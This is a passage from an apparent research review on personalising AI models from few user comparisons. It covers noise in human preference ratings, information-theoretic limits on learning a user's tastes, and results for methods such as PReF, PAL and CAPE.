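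Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, and the ranking changed with the group whose ratings they used. For example, Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, and LLaMA 7B fell seven places among those from Asia. However, rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely, so differences between small groups could be partly due to chance.

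In the US sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any single model to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but this figure is weak evidence for it. If four models were equally good and everyone chose at random, each would be chosen 25% of the time even if people's tastes did not differ.

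### How often people repeat their own choices

Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by asking the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair using personal information and the other not. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. When they had first called an answer much better, they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

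If a person has a favourite in each pair and picks it with the same probability $p$ each time, the repeat rate is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A rate of 68% corresponds to a $p$ of 0.8, so the person would choose against their own preference one time in five, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, if the comparisons are treated as independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance.

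By comparison, the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. So people in the memory experiment were no more consistent with themselves than those annotators were with one another. The two figures shouldn't both be used in the formula for lasting differences, because they come from different tasks and OpenAI's annotators had shared instructions.

People can be inconsistent even within a few minutes. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models at once. After each round, participants rated and ranked the models. The highest-rated model was also the highest-ranked in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their general wishes appeared much more stable. When the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that it still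 reflected their preferences. Seeing their own words probably encouraged some of them to agree, and the statements were general enough that people could often change their minds about particular answers and still agree with them.

Larger studies have tested how consistently people make moral decisions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When scenarios were repeated, people departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. A similar earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), found that answers to controversial scenarios changed about 10–18% of the time over ten sessions. Choosing a patient is very different from choosing a chatbot's answer, but the pattern fits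 the memory experiment, where people were less consistent when their preferences were slight.

Not all of this instability is error. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues found that they could not tell which from the choices alone. The earlier answers are better evidence of what participants want if they were tired, but the later ones are better if they had thought it through.

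Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no preference at all. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated a simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that there was nothing to have a stable preference about in 25 cases, that people had formed an opinion while rating in 14, and that they had misread or misunderstood the task in four. They classed only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

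These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. Participants also rated opening responses next to those of other models, so a plain greeting may have looked better beside a worse response. Still, the examples show why a system shouldn't try to learn a user's tastes from every rating. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of people's inconsistency, so developers can't rely on those traits to screen out unreliable people in advance.

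### Noise in training and evaluation

Meta encountered the problem while improving the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had three annotators judge which of two responses was more engaging. They trained reward models on different versions of these comparisons and tested them in two ways, once against the choice of one randomly selected annotator and once on only the pairs where all three agreed. The results for reward models that score each response separately were:

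| Training data | Accuracy on single judgements | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these comparisons | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The trained models were about four percentage points better than the untrained one on unanimous pairs, but looked hardly better on single judgements. Noisy labels shrink the measured difference between models. If a label is correct with probability $q$, an improvement of four points in true accuracy is measured as only $4(2q-1)$ points, or 1.6 points when $q$ is 0.7. Single judgements were still good enough for training because errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

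Nie and colleagues describe the conflicting labels as noise, but three people may also disagree because they find different things engaging. Keeping only unanimous pairs removes both careless choices and real differences in taste. That makes sense for a product that gives everyone the same model, but a test of whether an assistant has learned what one user likes would lose its most useful pairs. Asking each person to repeat their own choice would be a better way to check for careless choices.

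Some disagreement also arises because annotators have to choose between two answers when they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three people who judged them. People accepted 65% of all responses, and at that rate independent judgements would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. The finding therefore mainly shows that people are easy to satisfy, not that each response has its own group of supporters.

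When people are forced to choose between answers they find acceptable, their choices may be nearly random but look like differences in taste. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore separates the set of answers a person would consistently accept from how they pick one when they must, and both of these from plain error. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, which is some evidence of such indecision. A "no preference" option would let people report that both answers are fine.

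### How much of the difference lasts

The most direct attempt to divide disagreement into its parts is by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants and measured 12 features of each response, such as its length and whether it contained a refusal. For each feature, they split the weight that person $i$ gave it in conversation $c$ into three parts:

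$$w_{ic} = \beta + a_i + b_{ic}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average weight across everyone, $a_i$ is the person's lasting difference from that average, and $b_{ic}$ is a change specific to one conversation. The remaining variation in the ratings includes error and the effect of features the researchers didn't measure.

Lasting differences between people were largest for length. On average, a response one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 0.23 standard deviations higher, and the lasting differences in this weight had a standard deviation of 0.17. If they follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses overall, while 16% like length at least 1.7 times as much as the average person. The models in PRISM were told to stay within 50 words, so tastes might differ more for the much longer answers that assistants now give.

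For most features, the variation between one person's conversations was at least as large as the lasting variation between people. Part of the variation between conversations followed a pattern, with people valuing longer responses more when they had written a longer prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. An assistant could adapt to that without knowing anything about the user.

Squaring the weights gives a rough estimate of how much each preference affects ratings. Lasting differences between people in their preference for length account for about 3% of the variation in a person's ratings of responses to the same prompt, compared with about 5% for the preference for length that people share. The four features with the next largest differences (refusals, coherence, density of information, and lists and headings) add about 4% in total, ignoring overlaps between them. These figures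 probably underestimate how much people differ, because simple measures of a text can't capture whether it fits someone's religion or sense of humour. The estimates also depend on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the lasting differences in preference for length.

Even real differences were hard to detect in individuals. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated at only about 0.02. In their simulations, lasting differences of the estimated size produced correlations about this low, because the median participant had only six conversations. Developers can therefore be fairly confident that users differ in how much detail they want, but they can't tell from a few ordinary ratings which users want more.

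The repeat rates give an upper limit on the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people. When people choose independently between two responses, the agreement rate $A$ between different people can't be below 50% on average. With a repeat rate of 68%, the share is at most (68 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 36%. Because of the uncertainty in the memory experiment, this limit could be anywhere from about 15% to 57%. The limit applies to single choices, so it can be low even when people have clear preferences. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time has a clear favourite, but one choice is unreliable evidence of what it is.

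The actual share is still unknown because the two rates come from different datasets. In the memory experiment, only one person judged each pair, so it can't show how often people agree with each other. Community Alignment has many people's choices for the same prompts, and asking some of its annotators to repeat their comparisons a few weeks later would show how often they make the same choice again.

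## How can ten or twenty comparisons be enough?

Developers fit a shared reward model to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but one user may be willing to make only ten or twenty. Whether that is enough depends on how many kinds of user the system has to tell apart and how much each answer reveals about the user.

### How much an answer reveals

Suppose there are 16 equally common types of user, and all users of one type want the same responses. If each question splits the remaining types in half, four error-free answers identify a user's type by narrowing the 16 types to eight, then four, then two, then one. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so finding one type out of 16 takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

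Mistakes reduce what an answer is worth. Let $q$ be the share of users who would choose the first response in a pair, mistakes included, and let $e$ be the chance that a user picks the response they like less. The answer then carries

$$h(q) - h(e) \text{ bits, where } h(t) = -t\log_2 t - (1-t)\log_2(1-t)$$

The function $h$ measures how uncertain a two-way outcome is. It equals 1 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

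In the memory experiment, people seemed to pick their favourite about 80% of the time. At that rate, a question that splits users evenly yields 1 − 0.72, or about 0.28 bits, so collecting four bits takes at least 15 answers. If two responses differed so clearly that people picked their favourite 95% of the time, each answer would yield 0.71 bits and six might be enough.

How evenly a question divides the types matters as much as how reliable the answers are. A question that 15 of the 16 types answer alike yields only 0.34 bits even if nobody makes mistakes, and 0.07 bits if answers are right 80% of the time. Asking whether a user prefers a polite answer to a rude one is probably uninformative in this way, because nearly everyone will choose the polite one.

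Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, turn this reasoning into a method. They describe a user by a set of weights on three or four known attributes, such as helpfulness and humour. Their system keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and uses these probabilities to pick a pair of responses that the user is about equally likely to choose between. Each answer makes the weights that contradict it less probable but never rules them out, because a single careless choice could otherwise eliminate the user's true weights.

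With the 16 types and an assumed error rate of 20%, the first answer raises the probability of each of the eight types that fit it from 6.25% to 10% and lowers each of the others to 2.5%. After four answers that all fit the user's true type, that type has a probability of only 41%, because the calculation allows for the chance that some of the answers were wrong.

If answers are 80% reliable, ten of them carry at most 2.8 bits of information, enough to distinguish about seven equally common types of user, and 20 can distinguish about 47. But if users differed independently on 25 yes-or-no preferences, describing one user would take 25 bits, or at least 90 answers. Ten or twenty comparisons can therefore be enough only if the system needs to know very little about a user, or if some of a user's preferences help predict the rest.

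### Choosing one answer from a short list

A system that only has to pick the best of 20 prepared answers needs at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of information from the user, however complicated the user's tastes are. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their system learns nothing from other users. It represents each answer as a list of 64 numbers from a standard text model and assumes that how much the user likes an answer is a weighted sum of those numbers.

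In each round, the user chooses between the answer that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that are still plausible. The system treats every choice as correct and discards all weights that contradict it. This is risky in general, but the researchers argue that people's preferences are clear and stable during a short session about one task. If no weights fit all the choices, the system uses the ones that fit best.

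The researchers tested this on 960 people recruited online, some with questions about food and some with requests for images. In the food sessions where people followed their own tastes, the selected answer beat GPT-4o's default answer as follows:

| How the system chose the pairs | Win rate after 5 comparisons | Win rate after 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By the selection rule | 79.2% | 85.8% |
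| At random | 73.3% | 76.7% |

An answer picked blindly from the same list won 43.8% of the time, so most of the improvement came from asking at all. Each figure in the table is based on 120 sessions, and the nine-point advantage of chosen pairs after ten comparisons has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could be due to chance. But chosen pairs did better in all eight settings that Pădurean and colleagues report, including those with images and those in which people played an assigned character, which makes chance less likely.

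The sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes on average. That is a long time to spend on one dinner suggestion, and the user has to start over for the next request. To reuse the answers, a system needs a description of the user that also applies to other requests.

### Preferences that vary along a few dimensions

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) propose such a description in a method called PReF. They assume that people's preferences vary along a few dimensions that are the same for everyone. As a precedent, they cite a model that describes differences in musical taste with five factors.

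Formally, they write a user's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a weighted sum of $J$ base functions:

$$r(x, y, u) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

All users share the base functions $\phi_j$, each of which scores a response in some respect. Only the weights $\lambda_{u,j}$ are specific to user $u$. A weight can be negative if the user dislikes what the function measures. The user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards.

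Suppose one base function measures technical detail and another measures length. The technical answer about back pain scores 2 points higher than the plain one on detail and 1 point higher on length. A therapist with weights of 1 and 0.5 has a reward difference of 2.5 and chooses the technical answer 92% of the time. A patient with weights of −0.5 and −1 has a difference of −2 and chooses it 12% of the time. Once the system knows a user's two weights, it can predict how often they would choose one answer over another for any other pair, including answers about tax or cooking.

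If the base functions are known, learning about a new user means estimating $J$ weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used six or eight. If it were enough to know whether each of six independent weights was high or low, that would take six bits of information. Getting six bits would require at least 22 answers if each were correct 80% of the time, which is roughly as many comparisons as a patient user might make.

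### Learning the base functions from many users

PReF first needs comparisons from many people who judged the same pairs of responses. These form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and each cell records that person's choice. If everyone who picks the technical answer about back pain also picks the technical answer about a tax form, one number per person explains both columns. The method looks for the few numbers per person that explain as much of the table as possible.

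It does this in two stages. It first uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the $J$ patterns that reproduce the table most closely. This gives a rough starting value for every person's weights and every pair's scores. The method then trains a language model to compute the base scores from the text of a prompt and response, so that it can score responses nobody has judged. During training, the method adjusts the scores and weights together to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

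The rough start matters because scores and weights are multiplied together, and training from random values gave very uneven results. The multiplication also makes many solutions equivalent, since doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged. A penalty on large weights sets the scale and stabilises training.

Nobody has to decide in advance what the base functions should measure. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the main dimensions that emerged in one dataset. Its labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which were close to the traits the researchers had used to create the data.

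A larger number of base functions, $J$, can describe people more precisely, but each function adds a weight to estimate for every new user. With 40 answers per user, the researchers found little benefit in using more than six functions.

### Estimating the weights and choosing the next pair

For a new user, the system keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights to the user's choices. It uses logistic regression, as developers do for an ordinary reward model, but with only $J$ unknowns. A penalty again keeps the weights small, so that two or three answers don't produce an extreme estimate. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer finds quickly after every answer.

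To choose the next pair, the system keeps track of how much it has learned about each weight. Let $z$ be the list of differences between two responses' base scores. After a number of answers, the system computes

$$H = cI + \sum_s p_s (1 - p_s)\, z_s z_s^{\top}$$

where the sum runs over the pairs $s$ that the user has already judged, $p_s$ is the predicted chance of choosing the first response, $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ is the strength of the penalty. A large entry in $H$ means that earlier answers have revealed a lot about the corresponding weight. A pair with a large difference in some base score adds more to $H$. So does a pair whose outcome is hard to predict, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.01 for a 99% chance.

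The system then gives every candidate pair the score

$$\sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

and asks about the pair with the highest one. The score is proportional to how wrong the predicted reward difference could be, given any weights that remain plausible after the user's answers.

Take two base functions and suppose that $H$ has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the system knows much more about the first weight than the second. The score is then

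$$\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2}{10} + \frac{z_2^2}{2}}$$

A pair that differs by one point in the first feature scores 0.32, and one that differs by one point in the second scores 0.71, so the system asks about the second feature. In the back pain example, it would stop asking about technical detail and show two answers that differ in length.

The size of the difference also counts. A pair that differed by three points in the first feature would score 0.95, and the system would ask about that pair instead. The rule therefore tends to pick stark contrasts, which people can judge reliably. However, the score doesn't account for how predictable the next answer is, so the system may occasionally ask a question whose answer is almost certain. Oh and colleagues avoid this by looking for questions whose two answers are equally likely, and Bose and colleagues choose their rating questions by a related measure,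 the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user.

After the last answer, the system uses the weights to produce personalised responses. The simplest way is to generate several responses, score each with the user's reward function and return the one with the highest score. The assistant doesn't need retraining, so it can serve any number of users, each with their own weights.

### Results with simulated users and volunteers

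Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF mainly on simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 people with two traits each, such as liking short and humorous answers. In the other, it played the 1,500 PRISM participants, based on what they had said about themselves, and made about 110,000 choices in total.

The system predicted users' preferences as well with 15 pairs chosen by the uncertainty rule as with over 40 random pairs. A reward model trained only on one person's choices took more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. In these simulations, the shared base functions therefore reduced the number of questions far more than the selection rule did.

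PReF also did better with the simulated PRISM users than instructions based on the real participants' own descriptions of how an AI model should behave. The simulated users preferred responses that followed these instructions to unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, whereas they preferred PReF's 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. But GPT-4o simulated each user from a full profile, including the person's values, background and ratings as well as the instructions. The comparisons could therefore reveal information that wasn't in the instructions. Real people may also have tastes that aren't in the profile.

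A smaller experiment involved 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned each volunteer's weights from their first 15 choices, using base functions it had learned only from the simulated users with two traits. For the other 15 prompts, the choice was between GPT-4o's default answer and a version revised to suit the volunteer. The personalised answers won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

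This is good evidence that the approach can work on real people, since the base functions came from such simple data. But the average combines very different results. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, possibly because none of the base functions measured anything they cared about. The volunteers were also very similar to one another, and the answers were limited to one short paragraph.

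The experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from knowing the individual. All the personalised answers were revisions of the default, and revisions in a livelier or more concise style might please most people. Showing volunteers some answers personalised for somebody else would have measured this.

### Other ways to learn from a few comparisons

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) also rely on structure that users share, but have a neural network learn more of it. One network, the encoder, takes a handful of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden list of numbers that describes the user. Another network computes rewards from a response and these numbers. The system handles a new user by running their comparisons through the encoder, without fitting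 any weights.

The system can also use the distribution to choose informative questions. In simulated navigation and robot tasks, it performed as well with questions chosen this way as with twice as many random ones. For language models, Poddar and colleagues used two to eight questions without selecting them this way. When simulated users judged responses by either helpfulness or honesty, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a shared reward model. With four types of user, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all types agreed, so a shared model had little chance of doing well.

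*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version, each prototype is a point in a space of responses, the user's ideal lies between these points, and the reward depends on how close a response is to that ideal. For a new user, the system only estimates the proportions of the mixture. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted about 92% of their choices between summaries, and with twenty it matched its accuracy on users from the training data. But the users in this test differed only in whether they liked long or short summaries. Telling two equally common types apart takes only one bit of information, so ten comparisons should be plenty.

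Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three methods on their simulated users with two traits each. The scores after different numbers of answers, with margins of error of about two points, were:

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Variational preference learning does as well as PReF after five answers but gains nothing between ten and 20. Five answers already help a lot, even though identifying one of the 84 users exactly would take 6.4 bits, or at least seven error-free answers. The system can often find a suitable response without knowing exactly who the user is.

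After so few answers, the estimated weights are still very uncertain. PReF uses this uncertainty to choose questions but then scores responses with a single best estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the base functions but represents each user by a distribution over weights. A system can then distinguish a user who is indifferent to technical detail from one whose view of it is still unknown.

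The starting weights matter too. The penalty in PReF pulls a new user's weights towards zero, which would mean having no preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses learned starting weights, which need only a small adjustment to give good predictions. In training, the system adjusts the starting weights to a few of one person's comparisons, tests the result on that person's other comparisons, and then changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. This is called meta-learning, because the system learns how to adapt to people.

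### Tests on real choices

Results on real people's choices are much weaker. Cai and colleagues tested several methods on the actual choices of PRISM participants, using about three conversations from each new person to personalise the model. In an earlier test, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, also used PRISM, but with different reward models and a slightly modified version of PReF. The share of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly was:

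| Method | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 64.5% | 64.2% |
| PReF | 62.7% | not tested |
| Variational preference learning | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| PAL | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Meta-learned reward model | not tested | 65.2% |

Only the meta-learned model did better than a reward model that treats everyone alike, and by just one percentage point. So learning from a few comparisons can make predictions worse, because the system also adapts to people's mistakes.

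These tests are difficult for two reasons. The comparisons were whatever came up in people's conversations, so many probably revealed little about their preferences. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts and seldom judged the same responses. If two people never judge the same pair, their choices may differ because of the responses rather than the people, which makes the base functions hard to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues used simulated choices for this reason. Community Alignment, where many people judged the same responses, suits PReF better.

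But better questions may not fully close the gap. Lasting differences between people explained only a small part of the variation in PRISM ratings, at least for the features researchers measured. Even perfect knowledge of a user's weights might therefore improve predictions only modestly. Simulated users, by contrast, are designed to differ sharply. A test with real people, chosen pairs and overlapping judgements would show how much of the simulated gain remains.

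Besides predicting a user's choices, an assistant has to produce responses that the user prefers. Rezk and colleagues found that reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 percentage points could lead to almost identical responses. They used each reward model to steer the assistant word by word, although the reward models had been trained to score complete responses. Volunteers in the PReF experiment saw the best of several complete answers. Selecting among complete answers avoids this problem but takes more computation.

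For comparison, Rezk and colleagues also put examples of the user's earlier choices directly into the prompt. The task was to write titles for academic papers in their authors' style. With a 7-billion-parameter model, word overlap with the real titles was 48.9 out of 100 when the prompt included choices about similar papers, and at most 46.0 with the personalised reward models. A capable assistant may therefore not need a separate reward model to use a few comparisons, though it would still benefit from well-chosen ones.

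### Users who do not fit the model

Counting 16 types assumes that the user belongs to one of them. The system will assign a user of a seventeenth type to whichever known type best fits their answers. PReF has the same weakness. If a user cares about something that no base function measures, more comparisons don't help.

If a user mainly wants answers that cite sources, but the base functions cover length, formality and humour and not citations, the user's choices will look like a preference for length, because answers with sources tend to be longer. The system will then give longer answers, with or without sources. Its estimated uncertainty will also shrink with every choice, because $H$ keeps growing and only measures uncertainty about the weights of known features. Comparisons in which neither response offers what the user wants have a similar effect, but here the system may infer the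 wrong preference even when the user sees the right option and chooses it.

The base functions are most likely to miss unusual tastes. They capture patterns that explain many people's choices, and a strong preference that only one person in a hundred holds explains very little of the data in the table. Adding base functions could capture it, but everyone would have to answer more questions.

Cai and colleagues tried to help such users by giving more weight in training to people whose choices were hard to predict. Accuracy was still only about 38% for the tenth of PRISM participants with the worst results, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance could explain this, so it doesn't prove that the model fails atypical people. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person's result came from ten comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. It would take many more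 comparisons per person to tell whether a low score reflects an unusual user or chance.

A system could check whether its model fits a user by predicting some of their choices before learning from them, and give the generic response if the predictions are poor. This check is weak with few comparisons. A model that guessed at random would predict at least four out of five choices correctly 19% of the time. With 15 choices, it would get at least 12 right less than 2% of the time, but few users would answer 15 extra questions just to test the system. The system could instead test its predictions on choices users make later, during ordinary use.

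The assumption can also fail when a person's preferences change from one task to another. In PReF, the base functions depend on the prompt but the weights do not, so the model can represent a change that everyone shares, such as wanting less humour in a medical answer, but not a person who likes technical detail about engines but not about their own health. Such people may be common, since for most preferences in PRISM, the variation between one person's conversations was at least as large as the stable differences between people.

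## How much does asking add to what is known about people in general?

If an assistant's developers know what most people want from an answer about back pain, the assistant can give that to everyone without asking any questions. Asking is worthwhile only if it improves on this guess by enough to justify the user's effort.

*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) gives a formula for the most that knowing the user could add when there are two possible answers. Let $z_u$ be the chance that user $u$ prefers the first answer. An assistant that treats everyone alike does best by giving the answer that is more popular overall. An assistant that knows each user gives them the answer they are more likely to prefer. Their chances of giving the preferred answer are

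$$V_{\text{avg}} = \max\left(\mathbb{E}[z_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_u]\right) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{pers}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(z_u,\, 1-z_u)\right]$$

If 60% of users always prefer the plain answer and 40% always prefer the technical one, an assistant that knows only these percentages can be right 60% of the time. An assistant that also knows each user's preference can be right every time, so asking could add at most 40 percentage points. If 95% always prefer the plain answer, asking could add at most five. Asking may also add nothing even when users differ. If half of them choose the plain answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, both assistants give everyone the plain answer and are right 75% of the time.

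Knowledge of people in general is therefore most useful where nearly everyone leans the same way. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used conversations with simulated people to train an assistant and tested it on real people. It concludes that such training can identify the dimensions people commonly care about. The training can't fully determine which direction a particular user prefers on each of them.

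### How CAPE predicts preferences it never asked about

Bose and colleagues built a system called Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation (CAPE), which starts from what is known about people in general and uses questions to correct it. CAPE first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then questions each new user and updates its predictions after each answer.

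The simplest version sorts users into types. Suppose there are two equally common types, casual and formal, and that 90% of casual users but only 10% of formal users like a conversational tone. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type $z$ after an answer $v$:

$$P(z \mid v) \propto P(v \mid z)\, P(z)$$

If a new user likes a conversational tone, the probability that they are casual rises from 50% to 90%. This also changes the prediction for preferences the system hasn't asked about. If 80% of casual users and 20% of formal users like humour, the chance that this user likes it rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

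To choose a question, the system can calculate its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user on average. For a question about criterion $c$, this is

$$I(c) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[H(z \mid v)\right]$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits, and the average is over the answers the user might give. With two equally likely types, the uncertainty is one bit. Asking about tone would leave 0.47 bits whichever answer the user gave, for a gain of 0.53. Asking about humour would gain only 0.28 bits, so the system asks about tone first.

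A simpler rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. In this example, that rule ranks tone and humour equally, because half of all users like each. If half of each type likes British spelling, the rule ranks spelling equally too, even though the answer would reveal nothing about the user's type or other preferences.

The best-performing version of CAPE does not use types. It predicts the user's rating of each criterion, from 1 to 5, as a weighted sum of their answers so far, and measures information gain by how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the other ratings. It has about 12,000 learned numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language models that Bose and colleagues trained to ask questions. After the last answer, CAPE passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

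### Two users and five questions

Bose and colleagues illustrate the method with two simulated users who ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. User A wants a conversational tone, humour and real-world examples. User B wants formal definitions, a structured format and comprehensive coverage. CAPE asked them the following questions, where 5 means that the user strongly wants something and 1 that they strongly want to avoid it:

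| Question | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversational tone: 5 | Conversational tone: 1 |
| 2 | Humour: 4 | Formal definitions: 5 |
| 3 | Real-world examples: 5 | Structured format: 4 |
| 4 | Storytelling: 3 | Comprehensive coverage: 5 |
| 5 | Analogies: no preference | Precise language: 3 |

The first answer was enough to make the two conversations diverge. CAPE found all three of A's preferences after three questions and all three of B's after four.

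For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to ask questions, rewarding it when the final response fitted the user. This model also asked about conversational tone first, but then asked both users about academic citations, technical terminology, abstract principles and theoretical frameworks. It found one of A's preferences and none of B's. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE then asked them different questions 39–62% of the time across the study's four sets of tasks, compared with 0–28% for the reinforcement learning model.

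### A guess from the average does most of the work

The example shows CAPE at its best, and its average advantage is smaller. Bose and colleagues measured how well each response fitted the user on a scale where the generic response is 0% and a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences is 100%. The results were:

| Method | Questions asked | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
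|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask about preferences | 5 | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

A system that asked nothing and assumed every user had the population's average preference on each criterion achieved 72–82% of the possible improvement over the generic response. CAPE's five questions added another four to six percentage points.

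This average is a much stronger baseline than an ordinary assistant's default. It is specific to each task, so GPT-4.1 received a list of the criteria that matter for the question and the typical preference on each. The generic response was written without this list, and the judge could give it zero on any criterion it didn't address. Part of the average's success probably comes from reminding the assistant to include things like examples. To calculate such an average, a developer would first have to collect complete profiles from many people, and could then use the same data to ask better questions.

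Asking five questions doesn't guarantee a better response than a good guess. Reinforcement learning did worse than the average on three of the four sets of tasks, although the model learned from the same profiles. The model received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which of the five questions had helped. With 15 criteria to choose from, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions. On the mathematics tasks, the model ended up asking everyone the same questions.

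The percentages depend on how the researchers set up the test. They removed criteria relevant to at least 10% of tasks, which leaves out many general preferences that could carry over between requests. They also removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about, so the test provides little evidence about very unusual tastes. GPT-4.1 both wrote the responses and judged them. The users were simulated and answered more consistently than real people do, which probably makes their answers more useful.

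The simulated users may also be too alike. They come from PrefDisco, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. One of them is a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi who asks for help with a mathematics problem, and 19 of her 23 preferences are 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If most users who care about analogies want more of them, a guess based on the population average will usually be right about whether such a user wants more or fewer. Real users who care about humour or technical terms may be more evenly split, and asking them would then add more.

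Asking helped one group of simulated users more than another in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests of PReF, which personalises an assistant using each user's answers. When each new user had given fewer than ten answers, PReF had a higher win rate against the original assistant than a single reward model for everyone did. The win rate was about 10% higher for simulated PRISM participants and over 25% higher for simulated users whom the researchers had given contrasting traits.

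### How much it helps to choose the questions

CAPE's advantage over the population average comes from both what it infers from the answers and which questions it asks. To separate the two, Bose and colleagues had the same system ask about randomly chosen criteria. After five questions, random selection closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge of the user, and adaptive selection closed 24%. Random selection needed a sixth question to match that result.

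The gap was about 25 percentage points on average, so choosing the questions added less than one point to the final score. On the judge's original five-point scale, random selection was 0.01 behind the best selection rule in each set of tasks, no more than the usual variation between repeated runs. The researchers used whichever rule did best in preliminary tests, which was expected information gain for only one of the four sets. For mathematics, expected information gain scored slightly lower than random selection (4.34 against 4.36).

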